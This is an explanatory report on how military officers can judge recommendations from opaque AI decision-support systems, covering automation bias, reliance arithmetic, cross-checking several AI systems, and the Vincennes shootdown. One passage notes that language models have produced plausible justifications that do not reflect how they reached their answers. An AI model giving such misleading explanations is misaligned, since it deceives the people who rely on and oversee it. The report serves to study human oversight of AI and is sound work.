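# Training Military Leaders to Evaluate Opaque Machine Recommendations

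## What officers are asked to evaluate, and what they cannot see

A military decision-support system is software that gives an officer an identification, a forecast or a plan, which the officer may accept or reject. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), early systems relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added expert knowledge, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as typical data sources. *Deciding under algorithms*, a March 2026 analysis on the ICRC's blog, describes these systems, including the American Maven Smart System for identifying targets, as fully integrated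 into current armed conflicts.

Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons in how their mistakes lead to harm, which matters for training. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Under the law of armed conflict, that person must decide whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for the decision. This safeguard therefore depends on the officer's ability to tell a bad recommendation from a good one, often without knowing how the software arrived at either.

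### Identifications, forecasts and courses of action

Blanchard and Bruun sort the outputs by whether they indicate what is there, predict what will happen, or recommend what to do. An officer's chances of ever finding out that the system was right differ greatly among the three.

An identification ("this vehicle is hostile") is true or false when it appears on the screen, and the officer can sometimes find out which immediately by turning a second sensor on the vehicle or calling a nearby unit. If the officer orders a strike, someone may later examine the wreck, but if the officer holds fire, the vehicle drives away and perhaps nobody ever learns what it was. A unit may therefore learn much more about the advice it accepted than about the advice it turned down.

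Nobody can check a forecast such as "the enemy will move tonight" when the system issues it, but by morning officers usually know whether the enemy moved. Even then, the forecast can be hard to judge. Many forecasts are probabilities, and one quiet night does not refute a 70% chance of movement. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The officer's response can also change the outcome, as when reinforcements at a bridge deter the enemy from moving.

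Forecasts of human behaviour also have little data behind them. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024), Probasco, Burtell and colleagues compare them with weather forecasts, which rest on physical laws and enormous quantities of measurements but are still reliable only about a week ahead. Past uprisings number in the hundreds at most. Even unlimited data would leave some uncertainty, just as a thousand tosses of a fair coin establish the odds of heads but don't help predict the next toss. Probasco and colleagues therefore prefer a display that reports that unrest followed in 90% of the past cases with certain indicators to one that gives a 90% chance of an uprising. The first display gives an officer past cases to question, which a bare probability does not.

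A course of action is a plan proposed to a commander, and it is neither true nor false. The commander carries out one plan and never sees how the others would have ended. A sound plan can fail through bad luck, and a poor one can succeed against a weak opponent, so a track record of plans is limited evidence of their quality. A plan also includes choices about what matters and how much risk to accept, which are not predictions. Even the predictive part usually lacks a test. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 literature review which found that few tactical or operational models, other than those built on physics, had ever been adequately validated.

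Commercial products mix all three. A plan to cross a river tonight may depend on an identification of the units on the far bank and a forecast of where they will be at midnight. The ICRC warns that where several systems feed one decision, an error in one can cascade through the whole process. The commander who receives the plan may see no sign that it depends on a misread photograph.

### Where the opacity comes from

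A system is opaque to its user if the user cannot check, in the time available, how it reached its output. Complexity alone can make a system opaque. A modern learned model computes its output from its input using a very large number of numerical settings. These were adjusted in training rather than chosen one by one by engineers, and few of them correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. The ICRC's submission observes that machine learning can make it difficult or even impossible for a user to understand how and why a system produced its output.

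*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a paper on opaque military systems, argues that models that explain their outputs can be just as opaque in practice as models that don't. Probasco and colleagues cite experiments in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, produced justifications that fitted the user's expectations but did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. Such explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

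Secrecy is a separate obstacle that would remain even if every model were simple. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes AI whose workings even programmers generally cannot follow, used inside a national security apparatus that classifies much of what it does. Deeks is mainly concerned with Congress, the courts and other outside checks, but classification can also keep a field officer from learning what data a system was trained on, and a manufacturer may treat the design as commercial property. Probasco and colleagues lacked exact information about how the products they surveyed worked, and expected that military decision-makers might lack it too.

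The last source of opacity is lack of time. An officer with ninety seconds cannot compare an identification with a stack of photographs, as an analyst with a free afternoon could. With so little time, even a simple published rule is opaque. Advocates claim speed as one of the main benefits of these systems, so armed forces often want them most when there is least time to check their output.

All this is dangerous because of how the systems fail. Blanchard and Bruun write that they are prone to fail in settings unlike those they were designed for, and in ways a user may find unpredictable or barely perceptible. Sometimes users notice the fault only after significant harm.

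### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two errors that result from it. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, such as firing on a bus that the screen labels a missile launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, such as not looking for an aircraft because the warning system gave no alert. Their civilian example is the British Post Office, where people trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

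Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a machine's output when it is accurate enough to accept. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it occurs even among people who have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternative. They consider it potentially as harmful as automation bias, though it attracts less attention, perhaps partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

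Both definitions depend on how much reliance the machine's accuracy warrants, so a single bad outcome does not prove a bias. An officer who accepts one wrong identification from a system that has been right 99 times in 100, with nothing else to go on, has made an error but may still have reasoned well. The problem remains with better machines. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Stress makes the problem worse, according to the ICRC.

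The goal between these faults is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This requires the ability to tell the two apart and the willingness to act on the difference. It is hard to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found several competing measures still in use. Some common measures do not capture the skill. The rate at which people agree with a machine does not reflect whether the machine was right, and trust ratings measure an attitude, which may have little to do with what people do when the advice is bad.

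Officers with the same acceptance rate can differ in how well they judge a system's recommendations. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations on whether a vehicle is hostile, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Two officers could each accept 80 and reject 20, even if only one of them rejected the 20 wrong ones.

| | Officer A accepts | Officer A rejects | Officer B accepts | Officer B rejects |
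|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80) | 76 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Advice wrong (20) | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Officer A decides correctly 92 times, accepting 76 right recommendations and rejecting 16 wrong ones. Officer B decides correctly 68 times. B accepts four-fifths of the right recommendations and four-fifths of the wrong ones, which is what we would expect from someone who rejected 20 at random. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 80 correct decisions, so B's rejections made the results worse. B wrongly accepts 16 recommendations and wrongly rejects another 16.

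*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows that when there are only two possible answers, final accuracy equals the share of recommendations that are right and accepted plus the share that are wrong and rejected. If a system is 80% accurate and a person accepts 80% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on which ones the person rejects. The formula also implies that if *a* is the system's accuracy, a person who accepts less than 2*a* − 100% of its recommendations must end up less accurate than the system alone. For the system in the table, this threshold is 60%, so an officer who rejects more than 40 of the 100 recommendations will be less accurate than the system, however well chosen the rejections are.

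The arithmetic works better for identifications than for plans. An officer who rejects a false "hostile" identification is left with the correct answer, "not hostile", but a commander who rejects a bad plan still needs a good one.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the system's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation for each. The fuller display raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. They overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. The fall in overrides was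 too small to be certain of across all the groups, though the separate verdicts taken on their own did reduce them. In every group, the average participant did worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the advice. The participants were members of the public judging car prices for a small fee, so the results are weak evidence about officers. They do show that a new display can raise overall accuracy without making people better at catching errors, and a training course could have the same effect.

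The table does not show whether the advice changed the officer's mind. An officer who accepts a correct identification may have already reached the same conclusion. Most researchers deal with this by recording an answer before the advice appears and another afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies people as over-relying on advice if they start out right but change their answer after receiving wrong advice, and as relying too much on themselves if they start out wrong and ignore correct advice. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used some version of the two-step method. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first answer, and that people may cling to one once they have given it.

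### Three meanings of calibration

Writers on this subject use "calibration" in at least three senses, and good calibration in one sense does not guarantee it in another.

A system's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. If it attaches 90% confidence to each of 200 identifications and about 180 prove correct, its confidence is calibrated. Calibration is useful but limited, because a system that was right 80% of the time and attached 80% confidence to every output would be perfectly calibrated and still give an officer no help in picking out the wrong ones.

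An officer's confidence may not match the officer's accuracy. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of 50 judgements should be right about 45 times. A badly overconfident officer working with a well-calibrated machine will tend to overrule it too often.

Finally, the officer's reliance may or may not match the machine's accuracy. Such a match is roughly what Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin mean by "calibrated trust". Reliance can match accuracy on average but not in individual cases. Officer B accepted 80% of the advice from a system that was right 80% of the time, but showed no ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

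### What an officer can examine from the outside

Officers can sometimes judge whether to believe an opaque system's output even though they cannot see how the system reached it. For example, if the system labels a truck beside a road as a missile launcher, an officer can still ask many questions about that label.

The officer can ask for the test record, which shows how often the system has been right about launchers and how often it has mistaken other vehicles for them. But the share of alerts that are false also depends on the base rate, which is how common launchers are among the vehicles observed. If half the vehicles in the trials were launchers and only one in a thousand on this road is, a far larger share of the alerts here will be false, even if the system performs exactly as it did in the trials.

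The officer can also compare the present conditions with those the system was built for. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to recognise flooded buildings in images of Houston, which might not perform well in Germany or Russia. War widens these gaps because opponents change their habits and try to deceive. The ICRC notes that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting begins.

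An officer who knows nothing about the model may still be able to check its inputs and learn, for example, that the label rests on one blurred image or that the image is six hours old. Other evidence can come from a patrol, a second sensor or an analyst who has watched the road for a month. This evidence helps most when it does not depend on the same data, because two systems reading the same bad photograph can agree and both be wrong.

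CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders ask about a system's scope, its data and its interaction with people. It also wants armed forces to qualify operators, certify units regularly, and keep performance figures and incident records, without which there would be no test record to consult. CSET's case for these recommendations is sensible, but it does not measure whether officers who ask such questions reject more bad advice.

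How much checking is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If striking a harmless truck would be nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape, an officer weighing only those harms should be more than 90% sure that the truck is a launcher before firing. If the two mistakes were equally bad, anything above 50% would do. The law of armed conflict adds duties that this calculation leaves out, including taking all feasible precautions to spare civilians. A system may supply the probability that the truck is a launcher, but the officer still has to decide how bad each mistake would be and whether there is time to look again.

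## Does opacity make judgement more important? The "Alien Oracles" proposal and its critics

AI will make people more important in war, not less, according to Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They defended the same conclusion in a longer journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). Their argument comes from economics:

- Every decision combines data, a prediction, a judgement and an action. Prediction means filling in missing information, whether about tomorrow or about what a photograph shows. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth.
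- Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, faster and often more accurate.
- When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.
- People use predictions together with data and judgement, and in war machines can seldom supply the judgement.
- Cheaper prediction therefore makes human judgement more valuable in war.

In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay gives the example of a weather forecast. A system can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet compared with carrying the umbrella.

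The argument depends mostly on the premise that machines can seldom supply the judgement, and Goldfarb and Lindsay allow exceptions to it. If someone can specify in advance what to do in each situation, a machine can apply that one judgement to thousands of cases, and decisions move to the top of the organisation. They expect this in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Strategy and command have sparse data and disputed goals, so people keep the advantage there. Intelligence and planning fall in between, with plenty of data but hard judgements. In these areas, each new prediction calls for a fresh decision, and more people, including junior ones, have to make such decisions. The enemy makes all this harder, because once a system predicts well, an opponent has good reason to change tactics, feed it false data or present targets that are morally harder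 to strike.

Goldfarb and Lindsay first wrote this in 2020, before language models could draft a whole plan with the priorities already built in. Such a plan can look as if the machine has done the judging too. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, still concludes that AI will improve planning and short-term forecasting but that nobody can rely on it for judgement. Even if a machine proposes the priorities, the commander has to find them in the plan and decide whether to adopt them. The economic argument also concerns only how valuable judgement is, not how well officers exercise it.

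### What opacity adds

None of these premises is about opacity. A machine that showed all its working would also make prediction easier, and a commander would still have to decide what the outcomes were worth. To conclude that opacity makes judgement more important, we need the further premise that officers who cannot check the reasons for a recommendation must decide whether to act on it by considering the system's record, its fit with the situation and the consequences of being wrong.

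That seems right, but it combines two abilities. Weighing the consequences of mistakes is judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Estimating whether the machine is right this time is a prediction, and opacity removes some of the evidence for it.

Suppose a system recommends 90 strikes, and 72 of them (80%) are right. Suppose also that seeing its reasons would let an officer divide these into 60 strong recommendations, 57 of them right, and 30 weak ones, 15 of them right. If a wrong strike is three times as bad as a missed target, the officer should strike only when more than 75% sure. An officer who can see the reasons therefore accepts the strong recommendations and rejects the weak ones. The result is 3 wrong strikes and 15 missed targets, or 24 units of harm if a missed target counts as one unit. An officer who cannot see the reasons has to treat every recommendation as 80% likely to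 be right, and so accepts all 90 and makes 18 wrong strikes, or 54 units of harm.

If a wrong strike were five times as bad as a missed target, the threshold would be about 83%, and the officer without the reasons would reject all 90. In this sense, opacity makes the officer's view of the stakes more important, because that view determines whether the recommendations are all accepted or all rejected. But without the reasons, the officer needs outside evidence to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

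### The "Alien Oracles" proposal

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) doubt that commanders can do this sorting for the machines that will matter most, which would plan whole campaigns rather than identify vehicles. Andrew Hill is a professor at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, was chief of fires at Army Cyber Command when the essay appeared.

"Alien Oracles" starts from the premise that advanced systems will devise far better strategies than humans in some complex fields, because these systems can search huge numbers of possibilities and learn by playing against themselves. It then argues that the more creative a strategy is, the less a commander will understand it at first. Commanders expect reasons based on familiar principles and historical parallels, and a system tuned purely for performance need not work that way.

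Hill and Blair also do not expect explanations to close the gap. They compare a system's plausible but false account of its reasoning to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents, and they doubt that commanders in battle would have time to check even an accurate account. The commander therefore has to either act on a plan without understanding it or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who trusts such plans. Hill had worked on this question for years. At a War College conference that Hill helped organise in about 2018, one participant asked when a commander should stop trying to understand the machine and "hit the I-believe button", according to Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*.

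Even if all the best plans are baffling, most baffling plans could still be bad, because broken plans are baffling too. Suppose that one plan in a hundred looks absurd but is brilliant, and five in a hundred look absurd because the system has made a mistake. Then only one in six of the absurd-looking plans is worth following. The commander needs to know that proportion, but Hill and Blair do not estimate it.

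"Alien Oracles" also considers training officers to be better sceptics, but argues that this would not be enough. Questioning a machine takes time, and the paper argues that some of the machine's strategies will probably be so far beyond human understanding that no officer could develop a feel for when to trust it.

### Vicksburg and Move 37

Hill and Blair open with the American Civil War. In 1863 Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march an army deep into enemy territory, leave its supply lines behind and attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman predicted defeat but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect future commanders to doubt AI plans much as Sherman doubted Grant's.

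However, Grant's plan was not opaque to Sherman, who understood it well enough to object that the army would have no secure supplies and could end up trapped. Hill and Blair themselves write that Sherman knew and trusted Grant. Sherman had fought under Grant at Shiloh the year before, could argue with him in person, and knew that Grant would share the danger and take the blame. Sherman was also under orders to follow the plan, whereas a commander who receives a plan from a machine has no such orders and is closer to Grant's position than to Sherman's.

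Vicksburg is also famous because the gamble worked. By contrast, Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* attributes a significant proportion of Russia's casualties in the first year of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine to commanders who ignored the rule that armoured vehicles are vulnerable to soldiers on foot in forests and towns.

The other example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game shocked expert commentators, and some thought it was a bad move. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen it one time in 10,000. Later commentators judged that the move won the game, and AlphaGo won the match by four games to one. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and also finds it in simulated dogfights, where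 an AI pilot that strongly favoured head-on gun attacks beat a human 5–0. These attacks are so dangerous that human pilots may not practise them.

Move 37 shows that experts can mistake an excellent machine decision for a blunder. But as Simpson points out, nobody had to decide whether to accept the move. A person placed the stones wherever AlphaGo indicated, and little was at stake.

Go also suits machine learning unusually well. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself, all with fixed rules, the whole board in view and a clear result. Lindsay applies eight conditions that favour automation by machine learning, from Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, and finds that war rarely meets them. They include large sets of past examples, clear feedback on measurable goals, and a problem that does not change quickly. Lindsay thinks that war meets only one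 fairly easily, a tolerance for error, and that even this disappears in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue.

Hidden information may not be the main obstacle, since machines have also beaten strong human players at poker and team video games, where players cannot see everything. But those games have fixed rules, and a program can play them millions of times. Simpson accepts that a commander would train with a planning system and learn its track record, but notes that exercises do not include the real enemy, who adapts.

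A machine's recommendations also depend on what counts as winning. AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, so it ranked a move with a 90% chance of a narrow win above one with an 89% chance of a crushing win. The margin hardly matters in Go, but in war a similar setting could determine how many soldiers or civilians a plan puts at risk for a slightly better chance of success. Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve that kind of judgement for people.

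### Cross-checking one machine with others

Hill and Blair want commanders to base their trust in machines on comparisons between the machines, a method taken from artillery. Gunners proceed with a mission only when separately calculated firing data match within a set tolerance. Similarly, several independently built AI systems would analyse the same problem, and the commander would see a recommendation only if the systems agreed on it. Hill and Blair call this "calibration by consensus", but they are not using "calibration" in the sense that concerns stated probabilities.

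"Calibration by disagreement" comes from the way gunners adjust their fire. They expect the first round to miss, so they see how far off it was, correct their aim and repeat until they are confident enough to fire in earnest. Similarly, when the AI systems disagree, people would check for corrupted data, a hidden bias or odd behaviour in one of the systems.

The comparison is weaker for plans than for gunnery. Firing data have a right answer, so a tolerance around it makes sense, but two plans for crossing a river may use different sites and both be sound. Gunners also measure their error from the target, whereas a disagreement between AI systems shows only how far they are from each other.

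Agreement between the systems is stronger evidence if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three systems each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge will bear tanks, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1%. If instead a shared cause makes all three fail in 5% of cases, and their other errors remain independent, all three are wrong in about 5% of cases. That is fifty times as often, even though each system is still wrong only 10% of the time.

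| | Independent errors | Shared cause in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| They disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

When the systems' errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 times. With the shared cause, it is wrong about once in 17. That is better than a single system, which is wrong once in ten times, but far worse than a commander who assumed independence would expect. The systems with the shared fault also agree more often, in 86% of cases instead of 73%, so they may look more trustworthy. A shared failure also produces no disagreement that would prompt someone to step in.

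Hill and Blair ask for independently developed systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. That removes some shared causes of error, but different systems may still read the same satellite image or the same false report. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call widespread reliance on similar AI designs "algorithmic monoculture" and warn that it makes surprise and deception harder to recognise. An enemy who learns what fools one system will also look for something that fools them all. A force can at least measure part of the problem by testing the systems on cases with known answers and counting how often they fail together. Buyers are more likely to see each system's separate accuracy, which does not show how often the systems fail together.

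The proposal may also screen out the plans it is meant for. If only one system finds a brilliant strategy, the others will disagree, and it will go to people who, on Hill and Blair's premises, cannot understand it. The proposal avoids this problem only if strong systems tend to find the same surprising strategies independently.

Cross-checking does not remove the need for judgement either. Someone has to decide which systems count as independent, how close their answers must be and which decisions are too serious to leave to agreement between systems. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such judgements to move up the organisation when people can make them in advance. An officer who receives a unanimous recommendation would need to know how others had made these judgements.

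### Whether commanders need the reasons

Simpson argues that commanders are not entitled to insist on an explanation. Patients may refuse a treatment that no one can explain and accept a worse outcome, because the risk is theirs, but a commander who did the same would be risking other people's lives. Simpson concludes that if a military knows a system's plans achieve its objectives better and at less risk to its own personnel and to civilians, the commander has a duty to follow them. The commander would still have to confirm that the system suits the situation, but would have little else to decide. Most of the responsibility, and any blame, would pass to the institutions that tested and authorised the system.

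On this view, a good enough opaque machine makes the commander's judgement less important, which is the opposite of Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion. But the argument depends heavily on the military knowing that the machine is good enough. Simpson's own point about adaptive enemies suggests that a military will seldom know this about a machine's campaign plans. It might know it about a machine's identifications, because it can test thousands of them.

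Simpson also holds that when a plan contradicts accepted military principles, the commander can judge it only by the system's general reliability. That seems too strong, because a commander who cannot follow the system's reasoning may still know that a bridge in the plan collapsed an hour ago. As Simpson notes, an unusual plan also nearly always shifts danger from some of the commander's own people to others. The system's record of success does not show whether that shift is fair.

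Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, agrees that explanations matter less to commanders than many people suppose, but gives the human user much more to do. Wood thinks explanations mainly help engineers who design and repair systems. In the field, a short explanation may leave out whatever has gone wrong, and a long one takes too much time. Explanations can also be useless. Wood cites an image-recognition example in which two heat maps marked the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The two maps looked almost the same.

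Wood would rely on familiarity instead, and compares the user of an opaque system to a military dog handler. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, yet a good handler knows when it will behave and when it may not. Wood claims to recognise six kinds of sniffing in the family dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food Buddy knows is there and sniffing in the hope of finding some. A stranger sees only a dog sniffing, and Wood doubts that a written description would help much. Wood therefore argues that armed forces should give each system, or small group of linked systems, a dedicated handler who trains with it from early on. Wood fears that armed forces would be tempted to skip this if they had explanations, and would move generally trained officers from one system to another.

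If Wood is right, a general course on AI is a poor substitute for many hours with the particular system an officer will use. But building that familiarity depends on seeing how the system's recommendations turn out. A dog owner gets such feedback several times a day, while a staff may see only a handful of campaign plans carried out. *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) makes a similar distinction between software that identifies vehicles, whose answers users can in principle verify, and software that helps to plan operations. Wood also excludes systems that keep learning in the field, but even a system that doesn't could receive a software update that makes some of an officer's familiarity out of date.

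### Command intuition and the Taiwan exercise

Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to quickly grasp a truth that others would miss or reach only after long reflection. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that AI erodes this ability. Officers develop it by making decisions themselves, and an officer who habitually defers to a machine gets less practice. If so, officers will become worse at catching a machine's mistakes the longer they work with it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions, that colleagues routinely challenge it, and that headquarters keep a way of working without AI.

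In support, they cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations between 60% and 80% of the time even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. This is evidence of deference, but showing that officers lose a skill they once had would require comparing, over time, officers who work with such systems and officers who don't.

Gerras and Hill (2024) question whether commanders have much reliable intuition to lose. They take three conditions for good intuition from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: a predictable environment, repeated practice, and quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters often work under these conditions and make good decisions within moments. Paul Meehl found that where the evidence is noisier, as when psychologists predict how patients will do, even crude statistical formulas match or beat the experts. War seldom meets any of these conditions,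 and people who decide badly in war often die before they can learn from their mistakes.

This is a good reason to distrust a commander's gut feeling that an unusual plan will fail. But the same conditions determine whether an officer can learn when to trust a machine, and they make war hard for machines to learn too. Gerras and Hill reply that a machine can survive its mistakes and learn from them. That advantage is greatest in simulations, where what it learns is only as good as the simulation. Training can also create Kahneman's conditions for officers by giving them many cases with known answers and immediate feedback. This is much easier to do for identifying aircraft than for planning a campaign.

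Hill and Blair base their claim that scepticism slows decisions on an exercise held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. For the exercise, described in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) brought together technology and regional experts to discuss an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Hill and Blair describe these experts as leaders, and the exercise as a simulation in which they hesitated to act on AI recommendations. The AI assistant was also imaginary. It could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences, but the experts immediately wanted to know more about the system behind it and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room, so they had one more piece of advice to consider.

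Chivvis and Kavanagh report no timings and no comparison with a group that worked without the assistant, so readers cannot tell from the exercise how much time the questions added or whether they improved the decisions. They note that deciding more slowly could lose the initiative, but could also lead to a better decision if the machine's output includes options that people have overlooked. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and they also worry that under time pressure even experienced officials might go along with it instead of questioning it.

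Hill and Blair take the exercise as a reason to look beyond training, but Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that training and earlier experience with the system could determine whether AI helps or harms in a crisis. The experts had to ask basic questions because they first used the assistant in the middle of the imagined blockade, with no record to consult and no practice using it. Officers who had asked the same questions months earlier would presumably have had fewer to ask during the crisis, though the exercise did not test this.

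## Two air-defence disasters: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, and the US Army's Patriot missile crews in Iraq had trained on their systems before fighting with them, unlike the experts in the Taiwan exercise, who were using their AI assistant for the first time. Both still killed people by mistake. On the Vincennes, the Aegis combat system tracked an airliner accurately, but the crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. In Iraq, the Patriot system reported missiles where there were none, and its crews let the engagements go ahead.

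### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting small Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time an Iran Air Airbus left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Iran's air force shared the airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

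Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which showed what Aegis had tracked second by second.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder (answers radar queries with a code) | Only a type of code that airliners use | Also a code linked to Iranian F-14s, seen briefly |
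| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 13,500 feet when hit | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the centreline, turning to attack |

One crew member's figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the Pentagon had described an aircraft diving outside the air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Without the tapes, the Navy might have drawn its lessons from the crew's mistaken account of an attack.

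The data were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Military aircraft can send the same type of code, and Iranian ones sometimes flew along airline routes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in endorsing the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, as do Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who present the case as algorithm aversion. The inquiry does not go that far. Aegis supplied measurements that people had to interpret. On Fogarty's account, the crew reported a false altitude because they misread the data or unconsciously distorted it under stress, not because they decided to distrust the machine.

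### How the crew came to see an attack

The first mistake came about three minutes after the airliner took off. The sailor supervising identification had pointed a transponder-querying device at Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day let signals carry unusually far. The supervisor reported a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and others began to treat the identification as certain.

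In about the last half-minute before the order to fire, the sailor coordinating tactical information reported that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting. The sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. The senior air-warfare officer sat beside the captain and had a similar readout, but passed the reports on without checking it, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently. They could all have picked up the same mistake, much as several AI systems can repeat an error from one bad photograph.

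The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time on the gun battle. One gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and loose equipment fell to the floor. Repeated radio warnings brought no reply, probably because the airline pilot was busy with the climb and not listening to the distress frequency. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Rogers had declined to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but gave the order at about 10 miles.

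The crew's experience may also have misled them about base rates. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week, but few looked suspicious enough to challenge. A crew that learned from these encounters would have had almost no practice with a suspicious-looking airliner.

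The USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled judging the aircraft to be a regular airline flight, and its captain considered it no threat. So a crew could reach the right answer from the available data. But the Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not flying towards it, so the comparison is weak evidence of which crew had better training.

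Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft that came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and ignored warnings could have been an attacker at any altitude.

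### Three explanations for the false altitude

Navy medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously fit new evidence to the story they expect. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out the aircraft's falling range and others might have heard it as altitude.

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) describes another possibility, based on a reconstruction by the naval officer Kristen Dotterway. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number. It may have changed the airliner's number and given the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have received accurate data, but for the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

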